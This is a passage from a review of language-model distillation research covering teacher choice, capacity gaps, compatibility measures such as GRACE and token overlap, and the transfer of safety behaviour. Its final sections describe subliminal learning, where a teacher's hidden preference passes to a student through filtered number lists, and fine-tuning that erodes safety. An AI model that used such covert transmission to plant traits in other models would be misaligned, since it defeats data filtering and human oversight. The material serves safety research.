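Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the student's size and $D_S$ is the number of tokens the student trains on. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The other letters are positive constants the researchers fitted to their results.

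The formula adds the teacher's loss to a penalty for imperfect imitation. The last bracket makes that penalty smaller for larger students and for students trained on more text. The factors before it make the penalty larger as the teacher improves. As an invented example, suppose three teachers have losses of 2.60, 2.40 and 2.20, and imperfect imitation adds 0.10, 0.18 and 0.42 to a particular student's loss. The student's losses will be 2.70, 2.58 and 2.62, so the middle teacher is best. A better teacher stops helping when the next small improvement in its loss raises the penalty by the same amount. For a larger student, that happens at a lower teacher loss.

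The formula compares the teacher's loss with the loss the student could reach by itself, and doesn't include the teacher's size. Busbridge and colleagues found that size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly should be equally useful if they predict text equally well. The researchers conclude that the gap between teacher and student is one of learning ability, which includes both what the network can represent and how well training can find a good solution.

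*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the best teacher's size grows linearly with the student's. The paper derived this "law of capacity gap" from models with fewer than three billion parameters, then extended it to distillation at seven billion. According to Busbridge and colleagues, the rule is a special case that holds when every teacher has had the most efficient amount of training for its size, because size then determines loss. A developer choosing among released models can't assume this, since companies often train small models for much longer than the efficient amount.

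With enough text, ordinary training always does as well as distillation from even the best teacher, though larger students need more text to reach that point. If a developer must first train the teacher and will use it for only one student, ordinary training produces a better model with the same computing power. Distillation is worthwhile when a teacher already exists or will teach several students.

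### Twenty-four teachers for one student

Predicting web text well doesn't guarantee good answers to questions, which is usually what developers want. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, measured both. They trained teachers of four sizes on six amounts of text, making 24 in all, and used each to help train a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. This was pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. As in classical distillation, the loss had a data term and a teacher term, and a mixing weight, $\alpha$, set the teacher's share. At $\alpha=0$ the student ignores the teacher, and at $\alpha=1$ it learns only from the teacher's probabilities. The researchers tried six values of the weight for every teacher and reported the best. The table gives the student's average improvement on 15 question-answering benchmarks, compared with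 the same student trained without a teacher:

| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8.0B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 50 billion | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.4% | +3.2% |
| 80 billion | +0.9% | +1.8% | +3.6% | +3.9% |
| 100 billion | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

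These are relative improvements. Without a teacher, the student averaged 40.1%, so a gain of 4.3% would bring it to roughly 41.8%.

In the bottom row, the student gained most from a teacher its own size, and the gain shrank as teachers grew beyond that size. In the last column, more training eventually made the largest teacher less useful. Between 30 billion and 300 billion tokens, the teacher's own benchmark average rose from 42.7% to 46.6%, while its student's gain fell from 4.3% to 2.8%.

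The two teachers that tied for the best result differed greatly in size and amount of training data, but they were about equally good at predicting text. The 8.0B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens had a perplexity of 10.0, and the 1.7B teacher trained on 300 billion had 10.2. The student on its own had 12.2. The 3.8B teacher was most useful at a perplexity of 9.6. In this experiment, the best teachers were somewhat better than the student, and those far ahead of it, with perplexities of 7 or 8, helped less. The 1.7B teacher might have become more useful with further training, since its gains were still rising when the experiment stopped.

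The differences are small, and some of the pattern may be noise. The gap between gains of 4.3% and 2.8% is about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, and the 8.0B column rises and falls by nearly half that amount between neighbouring rows. The same order appeared on text unlike the training data, where the three largest teachers at 300 billion tokens improved perplexity by 7.6%, 7.4% and 7.2%. But on text like the training data, the student-sized teacher gave the smallest gain of the three, at 3.3%, compared with 4.3% and 4.0%.

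The difference between familiar and unfamiliar text partly reconciles these results with those of Busbridge and colleagues. Lu and Liu also found that, when the student relied heavily on the teacher, the teacher's loss predicted improvement on familiar text whatever the teacher's size. On unfamiliar text, the relationship between loss and improvement varied with the teacher's size, and smaller teachers often taught better than larger ones with a lower loss. Lu and Liu suggest that a small teacher is trained on more text, and so on a wider range of it, by the time it reaches a given loss.

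They also varied the student's size, this time training every model on 50 billion tokens. On the benchmarks, the smallest student gained most from the 3.8B teacher, while the two largest gained most from the 8.0B one. This fits the idea that a more capable student can benefit from a more capable teacher.

### Why a weaker teacher can help

The 0.7B teacher, trained on 30 billion tokens, was smaller than the student and had been trained on less data. It scored 37.8% on the benchmarks but still improved the student by 1.3%. A teacher with the same size and training as the student but a different random initialization improved it by 1.5%.

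The weaker teacher was useful at a mixing weight of $\alpha=0.2$ because the text itself carried four-fifths of the weight and could correct many of the teacher's mistakes. At $\alpha=1$, the same teacher lowered the student's benchmark results by 4.5%. Better teachers generally worked best with more weight, up to a point. For the 8.0B teacher, the best $\alpha$ for the benchmarks rose from 0.4 to 1.0 as its training increased, then fell to 0.8 at 300 billion tokens.

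At $\alpha=1$, every teacher that was clearly better than the student at predicting text improved the student's benchmark results, and every other teacher made them worse. A teacher must therefore be more competent than its student when it provides the whole training signal, but not when the student also learns from reliable data. Conduct training often has no such data, as with the question about blood-pressure tablets, so the results at $\alpha=1$ are probably the better guide to it.

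### Small students and long reasoning

Many developers train a finished model on a teacher's written solutions, without seeing the teacher's token probabilities. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested whether the capacity gap appears there too. They used solutions to problems from a mathematics training set of 7,500, and made two comparisons. In one, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote short solutions, and a reasoning model of the same size wrote long ones, in which it often reconsidered its steps. In the other, the teachers had three billion and 72 billion parameters. The table shows the average scores of students from the Qwen2.5 family on five mathematics tests:

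| Student | Short solutions | Long solutions | 3B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Students with up to three billion parameters did better with short solutions, and larger ones did better with long solutions. The teacher's size mattered less. The 72B teacher was clearly worse only for the smallest student. It was 0.8 points worse for the 1.5B student, but one of the five tests has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer on that test raises the average by almost 0.7 points.

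Li and colleagues suspect that small students know too little mathematics to follow a strong teacher. The gap was smaller for a 1.5B student that specialised in mathematics than for a general one of the same size, which supports this. They also suggest that small models learn better from text close to what they would write themselves. Training on strong teachers' solutions mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic words such as "wait" and "but".

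To fix this, they proposed mixing one part long solutions with four parts short ones. The 3B student trained on this mix scored 45.9, higher than when trained on either kind alone.

### Three objections

In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) accept that the gap exists but question whether it should determine a developer's choice of teacher. They raise three objections to how Li and colleagues tested it.

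The earlier experiment compared students only with each other, not with the same models before distillation. When Kajitsuka and colleagues added that comparison, they found that distillation had made most of the students worse at mathematics, so the earlier experiment had mostly shown which teacher harmed its students' mathematics less. Modern models have already been trained on a lot of mathematics, and further training on another model's solutions can make them worse at it.

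They also object to the choice of examples. Li and colleagues kept only the problems both teachers had solved, so that the students would differ only in the solutions they read. This is a sensible control, but it removes a strong teacher's extra correct solutions, especially to hard problems, whereas a developer would keep them.

Finally, some of the students were larger than their teachers. Developers usually distil a model to get a smaller, cheaper one, so those cases matter little to their choice of teacher.

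The re-examination also casts doubt on the mixing remedy. The mixed training used batches ten times as large, so it updated the student's weights a tenth as often. Because training was harming the student, fewer updates could have meant less damage. With equal batch sizes and a 7B student, training on the large teacher's solutions alone worked as well as the mixture or better.

### The gap on BIG-Bench Hard

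For a fairer test, Kajitsuka and colleagues wanted tasks that small models needed to learn. They chose 15 of the 23 kinds of reasoning puzzle in BIG-Bench Hard, those on which the teachers' average score was more than 30 points above the students'. They gave each student all of its teacher's correct solutions. The students had between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and all were smaller than their teachers.

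They counted a capacity gap when the less capable teacher produced better students at the smallest sizes and its advantage then shrank or reversed. In the comparison of 14B and 72B teachers, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks, and the gap appeared on eight of them. In the comparison of short and long solutions, distillation helped on ten tasks and the gap appeared on two. Three of the tasks show how much the results varied:

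| Task | Teacher | Teacher's score | 0.5B student | 1.5B student | 3B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out when an event took place | 14B | 97.6 | 78 | 85 | 97 | 100 |
| | 72B | 100 | 62 | 70 | 98 | 99 |
| Closing open brackets | 14B | 31.6 | 6 | 14 | 26 | 36 |
| | 72B | 61.2 | 11 | 49 | 56 | 40 |
| Sorting words alphabetically | 14B | 50.8 | 18 | 30 | 37 | 42 |
| | 72B | 68.4 | 15 | 30 | 39 | 57 |

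On the timing puzzles, both teachers were nearly perfect, but the two smallest students did much better with the smaller teacher. On the bracket puzzles, the 72B teacher was far more accurate and its students did better at every size. On word sorting, its lead was smaller, and its students did about as well as the others at sizes below seven billion parameters. Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that when distillation helps and one teacher is much stronger, the developer should choose that teacher.

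The stronger teacher seems to help mainly by supplying more correct examples. On the bracket puzzles, the 72B teacher supplied 90 correct solutions and the 14B teacher 49. Two 1.5B students, each trained on one teacher's solutions to the 44 puzzles both had solved, each scored 12. Across all 15 tasks, the 72B teacher's students averaged 68.0% and the 14B teacher's 67.5%. With equal sets of examples, the smaller teacher's students were slightly ahead, at 65.7% to 64.3%. So the stronger teacher's solutions were not individually more useful, which agrees with Li and colleagues.

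The evidence for the recommendation is limited, because only two of the 15 tasks, brackets and word sorting, showed a large difference between teachers and also benefited from distillation. Most tasks had about 100 test questions and most results came from one training run, so differences of a few points mean little. The researchers repeated four tasks with three random starting points, and the large teacher still led on brackets. They chose those four because the original runs showed no gap or little benefit from distillation, so the repeats can't confirm the gaps found on other tasks. With teachers from another model family, Gemma-2, the gap appeared on only one of five tasks.

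Choosing between teachers is pointless if all of them would make the student worse. On a counting task with a smaller gap between the teachers' and students' scores, the 7B student scored 82% before training and between 40% and 56% afterwards, depending on the teacher. A developer could have seen this risk by comparing the models' scores before training, because when the gap was below the 30-point threshold, distillation was unreliable on all three tasks the researchers tried.

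### What competence predicts

How well a teacher's competence predicts its student's depends on what the student learns from. When the student learns from token probabilities during pretraining, the teacher's loss is a good predictor of the student's loss on similar text, until the teacher becomes too hard to imitate, but a poorer predictor of the student's benchmark scores. When the student learns from written solutions, the teacher's accuracy matters mostly because it determines how many correct solutions remain after checking. If two teachers can both supply plenty of correct solutions, a developer has less reason to prefer the stronger one, particularly for a student with fewer than about three billion parameters.

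These experiments used photographs, ordinary text or the teacher's own solutions. None used on-policy distillation, in which the teacher responds to the student's own attempts. A student might learn more easily from a strong teacher that way, but these experiments didn't test it.

In Pathmanathan and Huang's safety experiments, a very small teacher damaged its student's general ability, but larger teachers didn't consistently produce safer students. These results leave open whether a more competent teacher improves the student's conduct. A developer might therefore need a competent teacher to preserve the student's skills, and some other reason to expect the student to behave well.

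## What has to match between teacher and student?

A good teacher is similar enough to the student that the student can use its signals, and different enough to teach it something new. Developers can predict this better by running the student on the teacher's text, or the teacher on the student's, and measuring how the two models' probabilities relate. The models' sizes and benchmark scores don't show whether either condition is met. Most of the evidence is about mathematical skill.

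### Four kinds of gap

Two models can differ in size, score, style of reasoning or token distribution. These differences often occur together, but they don't have to. Extra training on mathematics can raise a model's score a lot without changing its size or most of its token probabilities. Two models with equal scores may also solve a problem differently, one in a few short steps and the other with constant rechecking.

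Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, compared these differences directly. They had 11 teachers write solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five students on each teacher's solutions. The table shows four of the teachers and two of the students, with average scores on four mathematics tests:

| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's score | 3B student | 14B student |
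|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 91.1 | 29.6 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 66.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 85.2 | 33.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 74.6 |

The smaller student learned most from the smallest and weakest of these four teachers. GPT-OSS-120B was the worst teacher for both students, and the researchers suspect that its reasoning style was too unfamiliar.

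Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was used to test what predicted a student's final score. Averaged across the five students, the correlation was 0.01 for the teacher's size, 0.23 for the teacher's own score, and 0.49 for the student's surprise at the teacher's text, meaning how improbable each token was on average under the student's predictions. Low surprise is the simplest measure of compatibility, but it leaves a lot unexplained.

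### How GRACE scores a teacher

*In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how the teacher's text would change the student's weights. Its score, GRACE, needs only a small sample of the teacher's answers and access to the student, and doesn't require correct answers or the teacher's probabilities.

The researchers first calculate the student's gradient on each answer. The gradient is a long list of numbers giving the direction and strength of the change that training on the answer would make to the student's weights. They then compress each gradient to 512 numbers and adjust it for the answer's length, because long answers tend to have smaller average gradients.

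The size of these gradients shows how much the student would have to change, so small gradients suggest that the teacher's text suits the student. Their spread shows how many different directions the changes take, and a wide spread suggests varied lessons. Neither measure is enough alone, because text that teaches nothing can also produce small gradients, and nonsense can also produce a wide spread.

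GRACE combines them by splitting the questions into ten parts. It sets one part aside and uses the other nine to find the directions in which gradients commonly point. It then measures the gradients in the remaining part, counting movement in a rare direction more heavily than movement in a common one. After doing this for each part in turn, it averages the results:

$$\text{GRACE}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_j\frac{1}{\lambda_{ij}+\nu/d}\;\operatorname{mean}_{h\in i}\big[(h\cdot u_{ij})^2\big]$$

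Here $C$ is the number of parts, $h$ is the gradient of an answer in part $i$, and $u_{ij}$ is one of the directions found from the other parts. The number $\lambda_{ij}$ is large when gradients often point in that direction, and $\nu/d$ is a small constant that prevents division by almost zero. A lower score is better.

Suppose there are two directions, with $\lambda$ equal to 0.9 for the common one and 0.1 for the rare one. Ignoring the small constant, a gradient of length 1 along the common direction adds about 1.1 to the sum, while one along the rare direction adds 10. Rare directions carry a larger penalty because a change that comes from only a few questions depends on those questions being in the training set. A student that makes many such changes may be memorising examples. For a single training step, Panigrahi and colleagues prove a link between their score and this sensitivity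 to which questions are in the training set.

GRACE was tested on 15 teachers from five model families, each sampled at eight temperatures. Three students with one or two billion parameters learned school-level problems from the GSM8K dataset, and a three-billion-parameter student learned harder ones from the MATH dataset. For LLaMA-1B on GSM8K, GRACE had a correlation of 0.86 with the student's final accuracy, compared with about 0.55 for gradient size alone, 0.44 for spread alone and 0.11 for the teacher's accuracy.

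The most accurate teacher, LLaMA-70B Instruct, produced a student that scored 44.5%, 7.7 points below the best student. The teacher with the best GRACE score produced a student within 0.3 points of the best, so choosing by GRACE instead of by accuracy gained 7.4 points. On MATH, it gained 2 points. The LLaMA-1B student learned better from a Qwen teacher than from any of the larger LLaMA models, so a shared brand name is not a reliable sign of compatibility.

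The student's own answers were poor teaching material, and it scored only 4% after training on them. It had not previously been trained to solve such problems, and its answers were close to random. They produced larger gradients, pointing in more varied directions, than any other teacher's answers. *ThinkSafe* did get good results from self-written safety examples, but it instructed the model to refuse and filtered out unsafe answers.

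Panigrahi and colleagues used GRACE with teachers that write short solutions. It did less well when Yang and colleagues tried it on larger students and long solutions full of rechecking, with an average correlation of 0.59 and only 0.25 for the 14B student. When they used it to choose among six teachers from 200 sample solutions each, its choices were no better than always taking the largest teacher. Panigrahi and colleagues also point out that a teacher that keeps repeating itself becomes very easy to predict, so its gradients shrink and it scores well even if the student learns nothing. Speed is less of an obstacle, since *LESSER* (2026) describes a version that uses only the student's output layer, runs about four to five times faster and ranks teachers almost identically.

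### Unlikely tokens that the student already considers

Yang and colleagues propose a different way to find text that is familiar but still informative. They compare the surprise of each token with its rank, which is its place in the student's list of likely next tokens. Useful text, they argue, contains tokens that the student gives a low probability but still ranks near the top. Their rank-surprisal ratio for a whole solution is

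$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\sum_k\min(\text{rank}_k,100)}{\sum_k-\log p_{\text{student}}(t_k)}$$

where $t_k$ is the $k$th token. A lower ratio is better. As an invented example, suppose a student has written "You should" in answer to the question about missed blood-pressure tablets. It gives "take" a probability of 60% and ranks it first, for a ratio of 1.96. "Call" has 10% and is second, for a ratio of 0.87. "Telephone" has 0.1% and is 60th, for a ratio of 8.7. The best lesson is "call", a reply that the student would seldom choose but already has in view.

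The results for a seven-billion-parameter student show why surprise alone can mislead:

| Teacher | Average surprise | Rank-surprisal ratio | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 3.09 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 2.89 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 2.95 | 50.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 3.83 | 42.7 |

The most surprising teacher was the worst, but the best teacher was not the least surprising. Across all 11 teachers, the ratio's correlation with the students' scores averaged 0.86. The researchers also used the ratio to choose one of 33 solutions to each problem. A 14B student trained on those choices scored 78.6, compared with 73.4 when trained on the least surprising solutions and 70.2 when trained on randomly chosen ones.

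Some of that lead depends on the cap of 100 in the formula. With a cap of 50 the correlation fell to 0.70, and the researchers have no theory for which cap is right. They also tested the ratio almost entirely on mathematics.

Other researchers still favour the least surprising text, partly because it takes little compute to find. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, recommend the teacher whose opening tokens surprise the student least, which avoids generating whole solutions from every candidate. Familiar text may help only slightly when the answers are all correct and come from one teacher. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), choosing correct answers that were most probable under the student rather than the teacher raised average mathematics scores by 0.3 to 0.6 points but made no clear difference in coding.

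### Overlap in on-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation the student writes the text, so the question is whether the teacher's probabilities for that text are any use to it. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* measures this with an overlap ratio. At each position, it takes the $k$ most probable next tokens for each model and finds the share that appears on both lists:

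$$\text{overlap ratio}=\operatorname{mean}_t\frac{|S_t^{\text{student}}\cap S_t^{\text{teacher}}|}{k}$$

If each list has 16 tokens and 12 appear on both, the overlap at that position is 75%.

The researchers trained one student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with two teachers that each had four billion parameters and broadly similar scores. One teacher was a standard instruction-following model. The other was made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which is a model that has only been through pretraining. The student, also a base model, initially overlapped more with the second teacher and learned more from it. The student's overlap with the first teacher eventually caught up, but its score when trained with that teacher did not.

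When on-policy distillation succeeds, the overlap between the teacher's and student's most probable tokens rises during training. In one successful run it rose from 72% to 91%, and the shared tokens accounted for 97% to 99% of each model's probability. Training on the shared tokens alone worked nearly as well as training on all of the student's 16 most probable tokens, so the training mostly shifted probability among tokens to which the student already gave high probability.

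The mathematics of the update suggests why. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, show that the push on token $j$'s raw score has the form

$$p_{\text{student}}(j)\,\big(f_j-\bar f\big)$$

where $f_j$ is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's, and $\bar f$ is the student's average of that quantity over all tokens. The first factor makes the push small when the student hardly ever uses the token. Suppose the only possible openings are "No" and "Yes", and the teacher gives "No" 90%. If the student gives "No" 30%, the push towards it is about 0.64. If the student gives it 0.1%, the push is about 0.009, some 70 times weaker, even though this student needs the correction more.

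Overlap seems easier to achieve when the teacher and student come from the same base model. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) compared teachers that shared the student's base model with teachers that didn't. An unrelated 14B teacher scored clearly higher than a related 7B teacher, but it produced a much weaker 7B student. Overlap started higher with the related teachers and rose during training, while with the unrelated ones it stayed flat or fell.

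### Closeness without anything new

A compatible teacher can still fail if it has nothing new to teach the student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* tests this with a 1.5B student, R1-Distill-1.5B, and two versions of a 7B teacher. R1-Distill-7B, which had learned from the same kind of data as the student, helped only a little. The same 7B model after further reinforcement learning on mathematics helped much more. The student also closed a larger share of the gap between its score and the teacher's, so the benefit didn't come only from the teacher's higher score. A similar comparison with Qwen models gave the same result.

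In another comparison, R1-Distill-7B did not improve the student. With JustRL-1.5B, a slightly weaker teacher, the student closed more than 80% of its gap to that teacher. This result is harder to interpret because JustRL-1.5B began as a copy of the student and was then trained with reinforcement learning, so it was closer to the student than the 7B teacher was and had also learned something new.

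The researchers then reversed the roles, making JustRL-1.5B the student and its own earlier version, R1-Distill-1.5B, the teacher. The student lost almost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. When they used R1-Distill-7B as the teacher instead, the student fell back to about the same level, along almost the same path, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the student had at the start.

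A higher-scoring teacher could erase the student's progress because on-policy distillation rewards the student for matching the teacher, not for answering correctly. The two teachers evidently assigned very similar probabilities to the student's text, and neither had the habits that JustRL-1.5B had acquired. The larger model may have scored higher because it fit the same training data better, in which case it would have little to teach the student.

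The loss may also spread beyond the subject being taught. Li and colleagues found that students trained on mathematics prompts also moved towards a related teacher's level in coding and science. When the teacher was worse at science than the student, the student's science got worse. They warn developers not to treat the choice of prompts as a safety boundary. If behaviour spreads the same way, a developer who uses a less careful teacher to improve a model's mathematics could make the model less cautious, and should check for this.

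### How closeness and competence trade off

Wei, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility Matters*, express the two requirements as a sum. If $J$ is a model's average reward on a task, the student's shortfall from an ideal model is

$$J_{\text{ideal}}-J_{\text{student}}=(J_{\text{ideal}}-J_{\text{teacher}})+(J_{\text{teacher}}-J_{\text{student}})$$

Suppose the ideal model scores 95, the teacher 85 and the student 70. The teacher's shortfall accounts for 10 of the student's 25 missing points, and the gap between student and teacher accounts for the other 15. A better teacher reduces the first part, but distillation has to close the second. Wei and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of on-policy distillation, that among equally confident teachers, the student closes this gap in fewer steps with one whose internal representations of text are more similar to its own.

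Training that makes a teacher more competent often makes it less like the student. The capacity gap, where teacher and student differ in size, is one example. But reinforcement learning on a copy of the student can add a new skill while leaving most of its other behaviour unchanged, which may be why such teachers do so well in these experiments. It can also help if the teacher and student make different mistakes, particularly when the teacher is the weaker model.

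### Does the teacher prefer the student's correct answers?

Overlap measures closeness but doesn't show whether the remaining differences are helpful. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, propose a measure called informativeness. For each answer the student writes, they take the average difference per token between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities, $\overline{\Delta\ell}$, then compare correct answers with wrong ones:

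$$\mathcal I=\mathbb E\big[\overline{\Delta\ell}\mid\text{correct}\big]-\mathbb E\big[\overline{\Delta\ell}\mid\text{wrong}\big]$$

If the averages are −0.1 for correct answers and −0.3 for wrong ones, informativeness is +0.2 and training favours the correct answers. A negative value means the teacher's signal pushes the student towards its own mistakes.

Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base four teachers and found that the best-scoring one, a 4B model with extra reinforcement learning, taught worst. Its informativeness stayed negative throughout training. The informativeness of a 1.7B teacher with the same kind of extra training also started negative but became positive, and this teacher produced the best student. Informativeness stayed near zero for the two teachers without the extra training, and their students improved quickly and then plateaued.

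The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers report conflicting scores for the 4B teacher's student on the AIME 2025 competition problems. Their description of the training runs says the student stayed near 2%, but their table of final results lists 13.5% for the same pairing and method, against 13.7% with the smaller teacher. Averaged over seven tests, the student scored 28.1 with the 4B teacher and 28.6 with the smaller one. When the researchers replaced the base student with one that already had instruction training, it scored slightly higher with the 4B teacher, averaging 34.4 to 33.4 on four competition tests. These results support the idea that the best teacher depends on the student, but they don't support a general rule against strong teachers.

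A teacher that tends to score the student's correct answers above its wrong ones can still fail. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that, given one correct and one wrong answer, the 7B teacher that failed would give the correct one a higher average score 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the 1.5B teacher that succeeded. The researchers suggest that the 7B teacher's signals for individual tokens pulled in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out, but they didn't test this.

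### Guidance on wrong answers

A teacher's usefulness also varies within a single training run. Armandpour and colleagues sampled 200 answers from a student to each question, then restarted it from points where the answers diverged, to estimate how often each possible next token led to a correct result. This gave them the ideal change to the student's probabilities at each point. They compared it with the change that the teacher's signal would make, scoring the match from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The table shows the average match on two tests, BoolQ (reading comprehension) and MMLU (general knowledge):

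| Student and test | Student's correct answers | Student's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, BoolQ | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| 1.7B, BoolQ | 0.001 | 0.058 |
| 0.6B, MMLU | 0.009 | 0.048 |
| 1.7B, MMLU | 0.012 | 0.028 |

The guidance pointed in a better direction when the student was going wrong, although the difference in the last row could be chance. When the student is already succeeding, many of its differences from the teacher are stylistic, such as writing "4" instead of "four". A student that already tells the user not to double the dose would gain little from being pushed towards the teacher's wording. In actual training, Li and colleagues similarly found that leaving out problems the student already solved every time raised average scores by 0.4 to 0.6 points.

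Even on wrong answers, the match was weak on average and varied enormously from token to token. How much the two models disagreed barely predicted whether the guidance was useful. The best teacher again depended on the student. For the 0.6B student, it was a copy of the student with a correct solution in its prompt, which matched the ideal change two to three times as well as larger models did. For the 1.7B student on BoolQ, an 8B teacher had the highest average, but its lead over the best self-teaching method was well within the margin of error. Armandpour and colleagues measured only the direction of the next update, so their results don't show how much the students would have improved.

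### Bringing the two models closer

If a student can't yet learn what a teacher has to offer, a developer can first train the student on text the teacher has written. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the less successful of the two teachers compared, a 4B instruction-following model, wrote 200,000 solutions for this warm-up. When the student then switched to on-policy distillation, it started with much higher overlap than a student that had skipped the warm-up, and it stayed ahead. It had also received more training in total, which may explain some of the gain.

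The choice of prompts can help too. Putting the same mathematics problems in the format the teacher saw in training improved both overlap and scores. Using the teacher's own training problems also raised scores but made the student's answers less varied, so the researchers suggest mixing in other problems.

In long answers, the student's text can also drift away from anything the teacher would write. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens of the student's reasoning, accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than when the student continued. After 16,000 tokens the advantage was only 2 points. Limiting answers to between 3,000 and 7,000 tokens during training gave the best results.

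Developers can also weaken or discard misleading signals. Wang and colleagues capped the most extreme token scores, which raised the average for the 4B teacher's base student from 26.7 to 28.1. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) proposes dropping any answer where the teacher's overall signal contradicts a check of the result. This check requires an answer key, which questions of conduct often lack. Checking only once, before training, that a dataset suits the student may not be enough, because Huang, Cheng and colleagues found in *Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026) that the most suitable dataset changes as the student learns.

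### Does compatibility matter for conduct?

Training on unfamiliar text can make a student behave worse even when the text contains nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers trained models on harmless questions with answers written by people, and the models became more willing to produce harmful content. This effect was much smaller when the models were trained on their own answers to the same questions. This suggests that most of the harm came from the text being unfamiliar, which would favour teachers that write like the student.

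Correcting the student's own text also seems to pass on safety better than training it on examples does. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), the teacher had learned safe behaviour during pretraining, and a student of the same size had not. On-policy distillation made the student harder to attack than off-policy distillation from the same teacher did. The off-policy student could end up less robust than one given ordinary safety training without such a teacher.

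The requirement that a teacher add something new also applies to conduct. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the student as the teacher and puts safety guidance in its prompt. The "teacher flip rate" measures whether the guidance makes a difference, as the share of unsafe responses that become safe once it is present. A copy with a flip rate of zero would be perfectly compatible with the student but useless as a teacher of safety. With well-chosen guidance, this method balanced safety and reasoning better than an external teacher did, and the gains were largest in the smaller students.

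Even a teacher that starts as a copy of the student can become a poor match once it has new instructions. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that safety guidelines in the prompt change the teacher's style so much that irrelevant tokens dilute the safety signal. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), a teacher with a written constitution in its prompt ended up giving short, cautious replies with little variety. A student that copied it closely would learn to be terse as well as safe. The paper's remedy is to warm up the teacher before it starts teaching, so that following the constitution narrows its answers less.

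## What does the student pick up that nobody meant to teach?

A student can pick up a teacher's preferences, and even its willingness to accept harm, from text that shows no sign of either to a careful reader. It may also copy the teacher's mistakes more readily than its correct answers. Hidden traits pass most easily when teacher and student began as copies of the same model, but researchers have also seen them pass between unrelated models. Removing bad content from the training data is therefore not enough to stop a student from picking up a teacher's bad habits.

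### A liking for cats, learned from numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a language model could pass on its liking for an animal through lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. They made the teacher by adding an instruction to the model's prompt saying that it loved cats and thought about them all the time, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers.

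A second model discarded any sequence that might allude to cats, for example through the number 9 (for nine lives) or through 99, 97 and 116 (the computer codes for the letters of "cat"). The researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B on about 10,000 sequences, without the cat instruction, and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal. It answered "cat" 67.7% of the time on average, compared with 2.0% before training.

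A student can also pick up a preference from ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher told to love dolphins paraphrased sentences hostile to dolphins. A student trained on the paraphrases still came to favour dolphins.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with an argument about a single training step. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change to them, $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on number prompts respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, its own weights change by

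$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student's step points at least partly towards the teacher's change whenever that change affects the numbers, and never points away from it.

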